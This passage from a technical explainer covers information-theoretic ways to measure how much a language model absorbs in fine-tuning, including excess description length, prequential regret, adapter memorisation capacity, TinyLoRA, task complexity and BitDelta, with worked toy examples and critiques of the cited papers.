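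The order of the batches also mattered. When a copy was trained on them in reverse order, its accuracy on a mathematics test rose from about 57% to 70% in the first 100 updates, as it imitated the best answers. Its accuracy then fell back to about 57% as it imitated earlier and earlier answers. Both copies saw the same text, so the amount of information in the training data doesn't determine how much behaviour changes by the end.

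Most of the data was unnecessary for matching just the final accuracy. Training repeatedly on only the last of the 1,000 batches brought the Qwen model within one percentage point of the original on three tests. On the logic puzzles, the base model was 71.9 points behind the original. Training on the last batch reduced the gap to 0.9 points, and training on the full archive reduced it to 0.3. A smaller model, SmolLM2, needed more data. Its error was 5.2 points with the last batch, 3.0 with the last five and 0.9 with the last 50.

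The stored answers contain some reward information because rewards shaped the model that wrote them. If every batch in the mathematics run had 4,096 answers like the last one, the original training used about 4.1 million rewards. Anything the model learned from those rewards about the reward function had to be present in the last 4,096 answers for the copy to learn it from them. Sheng and colleagues conclude that much of the computing in reinforcement learning goes into finding a better distribution of answers, while learning that distribution from examples takes comparatively little.

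The toy example is an extreme case of the same difference. An algorithm with an all-or-nothing reward needs about half a million tries to find the target, but one 20-bit label can then teach it to another model. The number of rewards mostly reflects how hard the behaviour was to find, and can greatly overstate how much information another model needs to learn it.

### How one observed bit can unlock many

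John Wentworth asked a more general version of the question in *How many bits of optimization can one bit of observation unlock?* He conjectured that a system that observes n more bits about its surroundings can apply at most n more bits of optimisation to them. He defined optimisation here as communication, measured by how many bits the outcome reveals about a randomly chosen goal after the system acts on it. This differs from optimisation power, which measures how rare an outcome would be by default.

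The conjecture holds exactly in a simple case. Suppose a coin lies heads or tails under a cup, and the system can choose whether to turn it over. If the system can't look first, the coin ends up heads half the time whatever the system does. If it can look, it can always produce the target side, so observing one bit adds one bit of optimisation.

Wentworth then found a counterexample. A channel carries a million-bit message only if the sender also supplies the right 50-bit password. A sender who guesses the password succeeds once in 2⁵⁰ attempts, and so gets about a billionth of a bit through per attempt on average. A sender who has seen the password gets the full million bits through, so observing 50 bits adds about a million bits of optimisation.

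Each additional bit of the password that the sender knows doubles the chance of guessing the rest. A sender who knows 49 of the 50 bits gets the message through half the time, which averages about 500,000 bits. Learning the last bit adds another 500,000. The gain grows with the length of the message, so there is no fixed limit on how much one observed bit can add.

The million bits don't come from the password, because the sender already knew the message and somebody had built a channel that could carry it. *One bit of observation can unlock many of optimization* (dr s, 2023) examines the same question in a world made of a single tape of bits. To use the password there, the system also has to know the rules by which the tape changes. If we write those rules out in full, the knowledge needed always exceeds the optimisation gained. This may not hold if we measure the knowledge in compressed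 form, since rules can have short descriptions.

A base model resembles the locked channel in that pretraining has already stored many behaviours in its weights. A few bits from a prompt or from rewards may be enough to make one of these behaviours common, even if describing it from scratch would take millions of bits.

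## How much of the training data the model absorbs

Counting labels or rewards gives an upper limit on how much information a model could have learned from them. We can use the model's predictions to measure how much it actually learned. If training on some examples has taught the model something about the task, it gives the next label a higher probability, and so a lower surprisal. Prequential ("predictive sequential") coding expresses this improvement in bits.

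### Sending a model by sending labels

Suppose Alice has trained a model and wants Bob to have an identical copy. She could send him the weights, but that may take billions of bits. If Bob already has the starting model, the inputs of the training examples, and the training algorithm with all its settings and random choices, he lacks only the labels. Alice and Bob go through the examples in order and do the following for each one:

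1. Both run their current copy of the model on the input and get a probability for every possible label.
2. Alice sends the right label in a code designed for these probabilities, which takes as many bits as the label's surprisal.
3. Bob decodes the label, and both make the same training update.

After the last example, Bob's model is identical to Alice's. If Alice made further passes through the same data, Bob can repeat them without receiving anything more, because he now has all the labels. The bits that Alice sent were therefore enough to convey both the labels and the trained model. Their total is the prequential code length:

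L_preq = Σ −log₂ pᵢ₋₁(yᵢ | xᵢ)

Here xᵢ and yᵢ are the input and label of example i, and pᵢ₋₁ is the model after training on the examples before it.

Some of these bits describe details that no amount of training could predict, such as which of two equally good wordings a writer happened to choose. To remove them, Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, subtract what the final model would need for the same number of fresh examples. The result is the excess description length, or EDL:

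EDL = L_preq − n · L_test

where n is the number of training examples and L_test is the final model's average loss on examples it hasn't seen. The loss is the surprisal of the right label, in bits or nats.

Anyone who trains a model can compute EDL from the usual logs, which record the loss on each batch of examples before the update on that batch. EDL is the sum of the losses on all examples during the first pass only, minus the number of examples times the final test loss. If 1,000 examples had an average loss of 0.9 bits during the first pass and the final model's test loss is 0.6 bits, the EDL is 300 bits. On a graph of the loss during the first pass, EDL is the area between the curve and a horizontal line at the final test loss.

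In the toy example, suppose each of 20 training examples reveals the right setting of a different trait. The starting model gives each setting a probability of one half, so Alice sends 1 bit per example, or 20 bits in total. If the final model always gets every trait right, its test loss is zero and the EDL is 20 bits.

If the final model instead gives each right setting a probability of 0.9, its test loss is 0.15 bits and its EDL is 17.0 bits, compared with a KL divergence of 10.6 bits. EDL scores the model on the right answers, while the KL divergence averages over the model's own answers, including the 10% that are wrong.

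### What else affects the count

EDL depends on the training algorithm as well as on the data and the final model. Suppose the training set has 100 examples, five for each trait, and the updates are so small that the predictions hardly change during the first pass. Alice then sends about 100 bits. If later passes bring the test loss to zero, the EDL is 100 bits, although the target pattern contains only 20. An algorithm that learned each trait from its first example would have an EDL of 20 bits and produce an equally good model. Donoway and colleagues regard this dependence as useful, because algorithms differ in how efficiently they extract information. But it also means EDL values are comparable only when the training algorithm is the same, and a high value may reflect slow learning.

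EDL can also be too low. Surplus description length, an older measure, subtracts the best loss that any model of the same kind could reach, instead of the final model's loss. The best possible loss is never higher than the final model's, so EDL is at most equal to surplus description length, and the two are equal if training reaches the optimum. Suppose 20 training examples each concern a trait picked at random, and on average they cover only 12.8 different traits. A model that remembers these perfectly and guesses the rest has a surplus description length of 12.8 bits, but its EDL is only 5.7 bits because its loss on fresh examples still averages 0.36 bits. However, EDL can be calculated without knowing the best possible loss, which is usually unknown for a neural network.

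Donoway and colleagues prove that EDL is at least zero on average if no update is expected to raise the loss on fresh examples. Updates that are too large can violate this condition, as can continuing to train after the model starts to overfit. A single measurement can be negative by chance even when the condition holds. Measurements also vary with the order of the examples, so Donoway and colleagues recommend reporting the spread over several datasets or orderings.

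### Random labels, rare cases and missing concepts

Donoway and colleagues use a series of simplified cases to show what EDL measures. In one, the labels are random and unrelated to the inputs. If the labels are yes/no and the model always predicts 50/50, encoding each label takes 1 bit both during training and afterwards, so the EDL is zero however long the model trains.

This result holds only if the model stays unsure about fresh examples. Suppose it memorises 20 random labels in later passes and becomes overconfident, giving one answer to each new question a probability of 0.9. That answer is wrong half the time, so the average loss is 1.74 bits and the EDL is 20 − 20 × 1.74, or about −15 bits. If the model instead starts out overconfident, learning to be unsure lowers its loss and gives a positive EDL. A clearly positive EDL therefore shows that the model learned something that holds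 for fresh examples, though with random labels this may only be that the labels are unpredictable.

Suppose a rule applies to one input in 1,000 and saves 1 bit each time. Learning it improves the average test loss by 0.001 bits. Donoway and colleagues conclude that rare patterns add little to expected generalisation. Rarity affects the total EDL less. A model that learns the rule from its first instance has 1 extra bit of loss on that instance, and after 10,000 examples it has almost certainly met one. The rule then adds nearly 1 bit to the EDL, as much as a common rule would.

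The training and test examples must come from the same distribution. If all 20 training examples came from the rare inputs and the test examples came from the whole mixture, the model would need 1 bit during training and still lose almost 1 bit on each test example, so the formula would give about −19 bits even though the model had learned a correct rule.

Many tasks require several separate pieces of knowledge. Donoway and colleagues model this with the coupon collector's problem, which asks how many random draws it takes to get every item in a set. The 20 toy traits can serve as the items. The values below assume that the model learns a trait from one example and guesses until then:

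| Random examples | Traits covered | Loss per fresh example | EDL | EDL per example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 8.0 | 0.60 bits | 2.0 bits | 0.20 bits |
| 20 | 12.8 | 0.36 bits | 5.7 bits | 0.28 bits |
| 36 | 16.8 | 0.16 bits | 11.2 bits | 0.31 bits |
| 60 | 19.1 | 0.05 bits | 16.3 bits | 0.27 bits |
| 200 | 20.0 | 0.00 bits | 20.0 bits | 0.10 bits |

EDL per example first rises, because each new trait lowers the final loss that the formula subtracts for every example. It falls once most examples repeat what the model already knows. For a large number of concepts K, the peak comes at about 1.79 times K examples. The paper states that total EDL accelerates as the number of examples approaches K ln K, which is roughly when every concept has appeared. But under the paper's own formula, total EDL grows fastest at about K examples (20 for the toy traits), and its growth slows long before K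 ln K (60).

In the last of these cases, a model may quickly learn the format of an answer, such as writing "The answer is" first, but take far longer to learn the content, meaning which answers are right. Suppose the loss on the format starts at 10 bits per example and falls steadily to zero over 10 examples, while the loss on the content starts at 5 bits and falls steadily to zero over 1,000. EDL per example is then 5.0 bits after 10 examples, 0.75 after 100, 2.6 after 1,000 and 0.26 after 10,000. Someone who stopped measuring at 100 examples would see EDL per example falling and miss most of the learning. Donoway and colleagues therefore recommend scoring only the tokens that contain the answer, or teaching the format beforehand.

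### Can one example settle many bits?

Fine-tuning on very few examples can greatly change a model's behaviour, and Donoway and colleagues try to explain this with another simplified case. A learner considers m rules equally likely, then sees an example that fits only one of them, which reduces its uncertainty about the rule by log₂ m bits. According to their proposition, the example adds only log₂ k bits to the EDL, where k is the number of possible labels. With 1,024 rules, a single yes/no label could add 1 bit to the EDL while removing 10 bits of uncertainty about the rule.

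The proposition's conditions make this impossible. They require that exactly one of the m rules predicts the observed label, and that the same number of rules, m/k, predicts each of the k possible labels. Together they imply that m/k = 1, so there are as many rules as labels and the two numbers of bits are equal. With 1,024 rules and a yes/no label, 512 rules would have to predict each answer to meet the second condition, so neither answer could single out one rule.

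Without the second condition, one label can settle many bits, but the label then carries just as many. If only one of the 1,024 rules predicts "yes", a "yes" has a surprisal of 10 bits, and Alice has to send all 10. This contradicts the paper's statement that a single example adds at most log₂ k bits. But a "yes" is so unlikely that the label provides only 0.011 bits on average. The paper also says that the mutual information between a label and the rule can be as large as log₂ m even when the label has little entropy. That is impossible, because mutual information can't exceed the entropy of either variable.

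The explanation can be repaired by considering how many predictions one bit improves. In the earlier example, where the base model's characters were either all good or all bad, one label encoded in 1 bit determines every trait. The starting model had a loss of 1 bit on a question about any single trait, and the trained model has zero loss on all of them. The EDL is 1 bit, whereas it would be 20 bits if the traits were independent, even though the trained models would behave identically.

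### Eliciting an ability or teaching a new one

Donoway and colleagues want EDL to detect this difference between 1 bit and 20. They distinguish eliciting an ability the starting model already has from teaching one it lacks. Testing the model before training doesn't always reveal which case applies, since a model that has the ability but doesn't use it may score as badly as one without it. The distinction matters for safety because someone with little data and computing power could elicit a dangerous ability the model already has, but would need much more of both to teach the model a new one.

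They expect elicitation and teaching to differ in three ways:

- In elicitation, EDL per example falls steadily as the training set grows. In teaching, it may rise at first.
- In elicitation, the total EDL is small compared with the improvement in performance. In teaching, it is large.
- Adapters with few parameters begin to do worse than full training at about 0.01 to 0.1 bits of EDL per trainable parameter in elicitation, and at more than about 1 bit in teaching.

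The two versions of the toy example follow the first two patterns. When the traits come as a package, the total EDL is 1 bit for any number of examples, so the EDL per example falls from 1 bit after one example to 0.1 after ten and 0.01 after 100. When the traits are independent, the EDL per example rises before it falls, as in the coupon collector table.

By the paper's equation, EDL per example is how far the final model's loss lies below the average loss during the first pass. If the loss never rises, the total improvement is at least that large, so EDL per example is a lower bound on the improvement. The paper describes it as an upper bound on the improvement in expected loss, which would rule out the second pattern, a large improvement from few absorbed bits. After 100 examples in the package version, the loss has improved by 1 bit per question, but the EDL is only 0.01 bits per example.

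The evidence from real models comes from a companion paper, *Bits That Count*, which covers arithmetic, reading comprehension, science questions, instruction following and multi-step reasoning. It reports that when a model already has an ability, a few bits in a single example are often enough to unlock a large part of its best performance. Teaching a model an ability it lacked, to a comparable level, took orders of magnitude more information. Donoway and colleagues preview some of the results, including those for Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 models with 1 to 14 billion parameters. Randomly permuting the labels brought the EDL close to zero, as the theory predicts for labels with no learnable pattern.

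The most convincing result comes from an intervention. The experimenters first taught a model a skill, such as multiplication in operator notation, and then measured its EDL on a task that needed the skill. Before the model learned the skill, the task had shown the pattern of teaching. Afterwards it showed the pattern of elicitation, with information thresholds about 10 to 100 times lower. The experimenters knew which pattern to expect because they had taught the skill themselves, an independent check that isn't available for abilities learned in pretraining.

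A falling EDL per example doesn't by itself prove elicitation. Teaching produces the same decline once the training set contains about two examples per concept, so a study that starts with too many examples would miss the rise that comes first. Quickly learned formatting can also produce an early decline. Conversely, a learning rate that starts near zero can make elicitation look like teaching, because the model absorbs almost nothing from the first examples. The measurements should therefore start with very few examples, score only the answers and use one training algorithm throughout.

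The adapter thresholds are empirical, and Donoway and colleagues say their theoretical basis is still an open question. Small adapters can also work with reinforcement learning on large models. *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters* (2026) reports that updates often smaller than one kilobyte perform nearly as well as full fine-tuning. Abilities in real models may fall between the two cases. If a model knows 15 of 20 concepts, or knows all 20 but connects them poorly, the number of absorbed bits is more informative than either label.

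### Regret and the information in the weights

EDL counts only what helps with fresh examples, so it leaves out anything the model has merely memorised. To include it, one can subtract the final model's loss on its own training labels instead of its test loss. This gives the regret of the prequential code:

R = L_preq − n · L_train = EDL + n · (L_test − L_train)

where L_train is the final model's average loss on the training examples. A model that has memorised 20 random yes/no labels has a regret of 20 bits, while its EDL is zero or negative.

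Researchers have long suspected that these extra bits describe the model, since Bob ends up with both the labels and the model. But Alice used every bit to encode a label and none to encode a weight. Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Does Compression Imply Generalization?*, prove a precise version of the idea:

E[R] ≥ I(θ; Y | X) + E[D(P‖Q)]

The first term on the right is the mutual information between the final weights θ and the training labels Y, given the inputs X. The other term is the divergence between P, the true distribution of the labels given the inputs, and Q, the distribution that Alice's code implicitly assigns to them. This divergence can't be negative, so the average regret is at least as large as the information in the weights about the labels.

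If the data determine the result of training, this information equals the average surprisal of the final weights under the distribution the algorithm produces from such data. Up to rounding, this is the average length of the best code for the weights. When training also involves random choices, such as the order of the examples, the theorem does not count the bits that describe those choices, because they carry no information about the data.

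The theorem requires the final model to give the whole list of training labels at least as much probability as would someone who knows the inputs, the algorithm and the final weights. The average prequential code length is H(Y|X), the entropy of the labels given the inputs, plus the divergence. Under the condition, the final model's average code length for the labels is at most H(Y|X, θ), the uncertainty about the labels that remains once the weights are also known. Subtracting the final model's code length from the prequential code length gives the theorem.

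In the toy example with a randomly chosen target, a perfect final model satisfies the condition exactly, and the regret and the information in the weights are both 20 bits. But suppose the final model gives each correct setting a probability of 0.9, while the target pattern can still be read from its weights. It then gives the 20 labels together a probability of 0.12, whereas someone who inspected the weights could name them with certainty, so the condition fails. The conclusion fails too, because the regret is 17.0 bits and the weights contain 20 bits about the labels.

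"Description length" also has a narrow meaning here. If the inputs determine the labels, as they do when the target is always "all yes", the labels have no entropy once the inputs are known. By this definition, the weights then contain zero bits about the labels, even if training took a great deal of information from the learner's point of view. The theorem doesn't give the weights' Kolmogorov complexity, the size of a compressed file, or the length of a description for someone who lacks the inputs and the algorithm.

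Yang and colleagues say nobody can check the condition directly for deep networks, because the distribution of possible final weights has no usable formula. They expect the condition to hold when the model fits its training labels almost perfectly and many different lists of labels could have led to the same weights. Models that underfit violate it, and so may models that memorise so strongly that their weights nearly identify the labels.

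They then derive bounds on test error from the regret, but these bounds can't rule out any result. The proofs include the bits needed to specify which examples were in the training set and which in the test set. With two of each, there are six possible splits. If a model gets two of the four examples wrong, a random split has a one in six chance of putting both errors in the test set. The bound excludes only results with a probability below one in twelve, so it allows every test example to be wrong. The same calculation gives the same result for any number of examples and any amount of regret.

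Yang and colleagues compared regret with the generalisation gap, which is how much worse a network does on test examples than on training examples. They trained 540 image-recognition networks on CIFAR-10, a collection of small pictures in ten categories. They scored the data in 40 blocks instead of one example at a time, training the network on all earlier blocks before scoring the next. Regret had a correlation of 0.92 with the gap in loss, where 1 would be a perfect linear relationship. An earlier estimate of the information in the weights had a correlation of only 0.25. Results from 99 networks on CIFAR-100, which has 100 categories, were similar, apart from three badly underfitted networks with negative regret.

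Part of this correlation follows from the formula for R, in which the regret per example is the EDL per example plus the gap in loss itself. The comparison shows that regret is easier to estimate than some other measures of the information in the weights. But it is weak evidence that this information causes the gap, and it doesn't test whether the theorem's condition held.

### Predicting which feature a network will use

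In *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026) test nearly the same area under the loss curve more independently. They treat the accumulated loss above the final level as the description length of what the network learned, so a rule counts as simple if the network needs few examples to learn it. They then test whether this description length predicts which of several rules a network will adopt.

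Their theory assumes that a network adopts the rule with the smallest total code length for N examples:

total bits = description length of the rule + N × loss per example

Suppose a crude rule takes 10 bits to describe and loses 0.3 bits per example, while a better one takes 100 bits and loses 0.1. The better rule takes 90 more bits to describe but saves 0.2 bits per example, so the network should switch to it after 450 examples.

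To test this, Marty and colleagues trained networks to tell whether a handwritten digit was less or greater than five. The pictures also contained two clues that depended on the picture's supposed source. The colour of the digit was easy to use but unreliable. A small watermark was more informative, but using it required learning many arbitrary patterns. To measure the description length of the rule for using each clue, they shuffled the other clues to make them useless and trained networks on increasing amounts of that data. They then trained other networks on the original pictures and recorded the dataset size at which those networks began to rely mainly on a different clue.

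The predicted and observed dataset sizes had a correlation of 0.976 across versions of the task. When colour was the only alternative to the digit's shape, networks relied on colour with little data and on shape with more. When watermarks were the only alternative, networks relied on shape until they had enough data, then switched to the watermarks. More data therefore made these networks less reliable in settings where the watermarks meant something else. Adding more watermark patterns increased the amount of data needed for this switch, as expected when the watermarks take longer to describe.

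This is better evidence that the area measures something real, because the area's definition doesn't include where the switch happens. But the task was small and artificial, and each rule in the theory used only one kind of clue, whereas the real networks moved gradually from one to the next. Marty and colleagues suggest that pretraining shortens the description of complex rules, so that a pretrained network can adopt them with less data. This fits the lower information thresholds after the multiplication lessons.

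### Rewards and conduct

EDL doesn't apply directly to reinforcement learning, and Donoway and colleagues limit their analysis to supervised fine-tuning. Alice could send rewards instead of labels, and Bob could replay the training if both used the same random numbers. The limits on information per reward would then limit the length of her message. But a language model assigns probabilities to answers, not to the rewards they will receive, so it supplies neither a code for the rewards nor a final loss to subtract. The calculation would need a separate predictor of rewards, and the number of bits counted would depend on how good that predictor was.

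Even with labels, EDL measures how well a model predicts, which can differ from how it acts. Suppose each question has two possible answers and the model always gives the more probable one. Raising the probability of the right answer from 49% to 51% saves only 0.06 bits per question, yet it changes every reply from wrong to right. Raising it from 51% to 99% saves another 0.96 bits per question and changes no replies.

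The labels in fine-tuning are usually whole answers written by people or by another model. EDL therefore includes what the model learned about the answers' vocabulary, length and layout, as well as their honesty or politeness. Scoring only selected tokens helps when the answer is a number, but politeness isn't confined to particular tokens. Because the test examples come from the same source as the training examples, two models with the same EDL can act differently on prompts that the source never included.

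## How small the change that produces the behaviour can be

The last of the five counts is the smallest number of bits that someone who already has the starting model must add to get the target behaviour, whether as new weights, an adapter, a prompt or a set of training examples. It does not depend on how the model learned the behaviour, whereas excess description length, the measure that Donoway and colleagues proposed, depends on both what a model learned and how it learned it.

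### How many bits a weight can store

A weight written as a 16-bit number can hold at most 16 bits, but training uses much less of that space. In *How much do language models memorize?*, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) measured how much by training models on random text. Ordinary text wouldn't work, because a model that predicts a sentence well may have memorised it or may just know the language. Similarly, a model that gives the right value for 2¹⁰⁰ may have calculated it rather than memorised it.

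The researchers drew every token at random from 2,048 equally likely ones, so each token carries 11 bits and a sequence of 64 tokens carries 704. A model can predict such a sequence better than chance only if it has stored something about it. After training, they computed each sequence's surprisal under the model and subtracted it from 704 to get the number of bits memorised. If the surprisal is 100 bits, for example, the model has memorised 604. They added up the results over the whole dataset, then repeated the experiment with larger datasets until the total stopped rising. The highest total is the model's capacity.

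GPT-style models with between 100,000 and 20 million parameters stored about 3.6 bits per parameter. Doubling the precision of the weights from 16 to 32 bits raised the average only from 3.51 to 3.83 bits per parameter, so most of the extra precision did not add storage. These figures are lower bounds, because gradient descent may not find the most efficient way to store the data. If the same rate holds for a model with 7 billion parameters, it can memorise about 25 billion bits, or 3 gigabytes.

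*How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?* (Tan, Du and Feng, 2026) applied the same test to LoRA adapters attached to a small frozen model. An adapter's rank sets how many numbers the adapter has for each weight matrix. Attention layers move information between positions in the text, while MLP layers process each position separately.

| What they trained | Trained parameters | Bits per parameter |
|---|---|---|
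| All weights of the model | 2.2 million | 3.95 |
| Rank-16 adapter on all layers | 197,000 | 3.40 |
| Rank-5 adapter on MLP layers | 38,000 | 3.06 |
| Rank-8 adapter on attention layers | 37,000 | 2.03 |
| Rank-1 adapter on all layers | 12,000 | 2.39 |

Longer training would have raised all these numbers slightly. Rank-1 adapters on Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters stored between 2.0 and 2.5 bits per adapter parameter, and those figures were also still rising when training ended. A rank-16 adapter for a 7-billion-parameter model has about 40 million parameters, so at 2 bits each it can hold 10 megabytes of random data.

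Pretraining did not create this storage capacity. An adapter on a network with random weights at first stored only 0.71 bits per parameter, because the network's output values were too small to give any token a probability above about 2%. When Tan and colleagues added a single trainable number to scale the outputs, the adapter stored 3.23 bits per parameter, compared with 2.96 on a pretrained network with the same addition.

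Ordinary fine-tuning uses very little of an adapter's capacity. In another experiment, an adapter with 2.2 million parameters learned three-digit addition, either from 2,000 examples or from rewards on the same questions. Both methods raised accuracy from 77% to about 94% or slightly higher. To estimate what the adapters had stored about particular questions, Tan and colleagues measured how many more bits the adapters saved on the training answers than on fresh ones, then subtracted the same difference for adapters trained on other sums. The adapters trained on examples had stored about 193 bits specific to their training set, and those trained on rewards about 57. These figures exclude what the adapters learned about addition in general, but an adapter of this size has room for over 4 million bits.

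The two methods differed more on secrets that the experimenters planted in the training data, such as a random two-digit code for a fictitious user. Training on examples stored 92% of the bits in the two-digit codes and 60% of those in eight-digit ones. Training on rewards stored none, because the model rarely or never guessed a code and so received almost no rewards.

### Updates of a few numbers

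If fine-tuning leaves most of an adapter empty, a much smaller one might do. *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters* tests how small it can be. For a model with 8 billion parameters, ordinary LoRA can't go below the 3 million numbers of Thinking Machines' smallest adapter. The paper's method, TinyLoRA, first splits each weight matrix W into directions, ordered by how strongly the matrix acts along them. It keeps only the strongest few and trains a handful of numbers that recombine them:

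W′ = W + UΣ(v₁P₁ + … + vₖPₖ)Vᵀ

U, Σ and V hold the strongest directions and their strengths, and the matrices P are random and stay fixed. Training changes only the numbers v₁ to vₖ. All layers can share these numbers, so an update can consist of a single number.

The main test was GSM8K, a set of school mathematics word problems. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct scored 76% before this training. Training with rewards for correct answers raised the score to 91% with 13 trained parameters and 95% with 120. Training on example solutions instead raised it to only 83% with 13 parameters and 84% with 120. Each parameter takes 16 bits, so the 13 parameters take 208 bits, or 26 bytes.

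Training used about 90,000 rewards, from three passes over 7,500 problems with four attempts each. At an estimated one bit per episode, they could have supplied up to 90,000 bits. But the starting weights and the random matrices were fixed in advance, so everything the model learned from the rewards had to fit into 208 bits. Counting rewards therefore overestimates what the model kept by a factor of more than 400.

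The paper suggests that learning from examples takes more capacity because imitating a solution doesn't show a model which features matter, so it has to fit the wording as well as the reasoning. With rewards, the features that make answers right are correlated with high scores, while the others vary independently of the scores and cancel out over many attempts. In the addition experiment, the adapters trained on examples had stored about three times as much detail at the same accuracy, which fits this explanation. The example solutions may also have been unlike anything the model would write itself, which could make them harder to imitate with few parameters. The paper acknowledges that results may change when a model trains directly on its own outputs. This is worth testing because Sheng and colleagues' copies learned well by imitating answers from a closely related model.

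The gain from 76% to 91% also needs some caution, because in the paper's experiment on harder mathematics the 7-billion-parameter model scores 88.2% on GSM8K before training, a figure taken from earlier work, and training 13 numbers raises this only to 91.8%. The benefit is clearer on the harder tests. Averaged over six tests, including GSM8K, the score rose from 40.3% to 50.1% with 13 numbers and to 55.2% with full training, so training 13 numbers gave about two thirds of the full gain. Llama models barely improved with fewer than five trained numbers, and Qwen models generally needed about a tenth as many parameters as Llama models for the same performance. Qwen's pretraining data may have included similar problems. The results also cover only mathematics, and the starting models had already received post-training.

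*Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* (2025) covers more kinds of task and measures how much of the gap between the pretrained model and the fully fine-tuned one a small update can close. Training 10 to 100 randomly chosen parameters closed up to half of the gap, and training thousands to tens of thousands closed 95% of it. The share closed follows a logistic curve as the number of parameters grows. The paper presents its parameter counts as upper bounds, since a better choice of parameters might need fewer.

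A random choice of parameters takes few bits to describe, because anyone with the same random number generator can reproduce it from a short seed. If someone instead picked the best parameters by hand, they would have to record the position of each one. Identifying one parameter out of 7 billion takes about 33 bits, about twice the 16 bits used to store its value.

### Task complexity

*Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues, 2026) compares the sizes of adapters, prompts and sets of examples by treating each as a computer program and measuring its length. Counting trained parameters doesn't allow this comparison.

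In 2023, Zhou and colleagues found that 1,000 examples were enough to turn a pretrained model into a good instruction follower. They proposed the superficial alignment hypothesis, which holds that a model learns almost all its knowledge and abilities in pretraining and that later training mainly teaches it style and format. Supporters pointed to the small number of examples, the small number of trained parameters, or the success of prompts that change no weights. Critics replied that performance on many tasks keeps improving with much more fine-tuning. The dispute remained unsettled because nobody had defined "knowledge" or "superficial" precisely enough to decide who was right.

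In the new definition, a task T consists of a distribution of inputs and a rule for scoring answers. A program's score is its average over those inputs. The complexity of the task at performance δ is the length of the shortest program that scores at least δ:

C(T_δ) = min { length(P) : score(P) ≥ δ }

The conditional complexity C(T_δ | θ) is the length of the shortest such program when it can also read a model's weights θ. The difference between the two is the information that the model contains about the task:

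I(T_δ; θ) = C(T_δ) − C(T_δ | θ)

Task complexity extends Kolmogorov complexity from a single string to a task with many inputs, and allows some mistakes. As the required score rises, the shortest program that achieves it stays the same length or gets longer.

In the toy example, suppose the program can read a model that represents all 20 traits, and the target is a random pattern of them. Specifying the pattern exactly takes 20 bits, plus a fixed amount of code. If getting at least 18 traits right is enough, each pattern works for 211 different targets. Covering every target then takes at least 2²⁰/211 patterns, and choosing among that many takes about 12.3 bits, which equals the optimisation power of getting at least 18 traits right. If the model's characters are either good in all ways or bad in all ways, one bit is enough. Without the model, the program would also have to define politeness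 and the other 19 traits, which might take millions of bits.

In these terms, the superficial alignment hypothesis is that many useful tasks have high complexity on their own but low complexity given a pretrained model. Vergara-Browne and colleagues see no principled way to choose a threshold for "low", so they instead report how the score changes with program length.

### Three ways to build a short program

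They built programs in three ways, one for each kind of evidence for the hypothesis.

- **Compressed data.** The program contains some training examples and trains the model on them. It stores them almost as Alice sent her labels to Bob, with the updated model decoding each new batch, but it has to include the inputs too.
- **Adapters.** The program contains the trained numbers of a LoRA adapter, at 16 bits each. One variant also learns how many numbers each layer needs and how precisely to store them.
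- **Compressed prompts.** The program contains a few worked examples, sometimes with an explanation of the task, and puts them in front of every question. The weights stay as they are.

The length includes the Python script and the data, adapter or prompt. It excludes the software libraries the script calls, which count as part of the programming language. It also excludes the work of finding the program, however many attempts that took.

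If a program reaches a given score, the task's complexity at that score is at most the program's length. It could be lower, because a shorter program might reach the same score. No general procedure can compute task complexity, because it includes Kolmogorov complexity as a special case. Trying every shorter program wouldn't solve this, because some would run for ever and we can't always tell which.

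Some of the measured lengths are certainly too high. Ordinary zip compression made the weights about 20% smaller, but the team left it out because it slowed the experiments down. They also did not try TinyLoRA, and they trained their adapters on examples, not rewards. However, when they combined stored data with a few trained numbers, the result did not improve on the best programs. This could mean that the bounds are already tight, or only that this combination was poor.

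### What the programs achieved

Before adaptation, the pretrained models scored between 2.6% and 29.6% on GSM8K. A program of 4,358 bits (545 bytes) raised the score of Olmo3-32B, a model with 32 billion parameters, to 72.2%. Most of those bits are code. A script that runs the model without adapting it takes 2,952 bits, so the adaptation added about 1,400. For Olmo3-7B, a smaller version, a program of 3,992 bits raised the English-to-French translation score from 22.6 to 34.4 on BLEU, which measures overlap with a reference translation.

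Further improvement took far more bits. Olmo3-32B reached 78.4% on GSM8K with a program of about 1.2 million bits, roughly the size of one photograph. That is about 275 times as many bits as it needed to reach 72.2%, for a gain of about six points, and even the longest programs did little better. Both sides of the dispute can be right, because a very short program gives most of the performance, and the rest may take far more information than anyone has yet supplied.

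The shortest useful programs were prompts. Compressed data worked best at medium lengths, and adapters gave the highest scores but needed the most bits. This ranking depends partly on how much code each method needs. The script for LoRA takes 8,376 bits, compared with 3,704 for a prompt and 2,832 for compressed data. If TinyLoRA needed a script as long as LoRA's, its 208 trained bits would be only about 2% of the program. The script could be much shorter if a standard library contained the method. For updates this small, the constant that depends on the programming language can be larger than the update.

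Vergara-Browne and colleagues also compared each model before and after post-training. Before post-training, the best score they could get from Olmo3-7B on GSM8K was 67.6%, which took a program of about 5 million bits. After post-training, making the program longer than about 10,000 bits barely improved the score. On this measure, the length needed for the best score fell by a factor of about 500.

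However, the post-training data for these models included training material for GSM8K and the instruction-following test. The drop may therefore partly reflect training on these tasks, rather than post-training making abilities easier to reach in general. In either case, post-training stored the missing bits in the weights, which the program can read without adding to its length. Olmo3's developers used about 45 billion tokens to produce its post-trained weights.

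### One bit per parameter

Another way to estimate the size of a change is to compress the difference between a model's weights before and after fine-tuning. For each weight matrix, *BitDelta* (Liu, Xiao and colleagues, 2024) records whether each weight went up or down, plus one number for the average size of the changes. If three weights change by +0.3, −0.1 and +0.2, the average size is 0.2 and the compressed changes are +0.2, −0.2 and +0.2. *BitDelta* then adjusts the size for each matrix so that the compressed model's outputs match those of the original fine-tuned model more closely, which took only 200 updates on generic internet text.

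The method worked on models with up to 70 billion parameters. The table shows scores for three Llama 2 models on GSM8K and on TruthfulQA, a test of whether a model repeats common misconceptions.

| Model and test | Pretrained | Fine-tuned | Compressed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7B, TruthfulQA | 39.0 | 45.3 | 45.0 |
| 7B, GSM8K | 13.6 | 22.7 | 20.2 |
| 13B, GSM8K | 22.7 | 33.1 | 31.9 |
| 70B, TruthfulQA | 44.8 | 52.8 | 51.4 |
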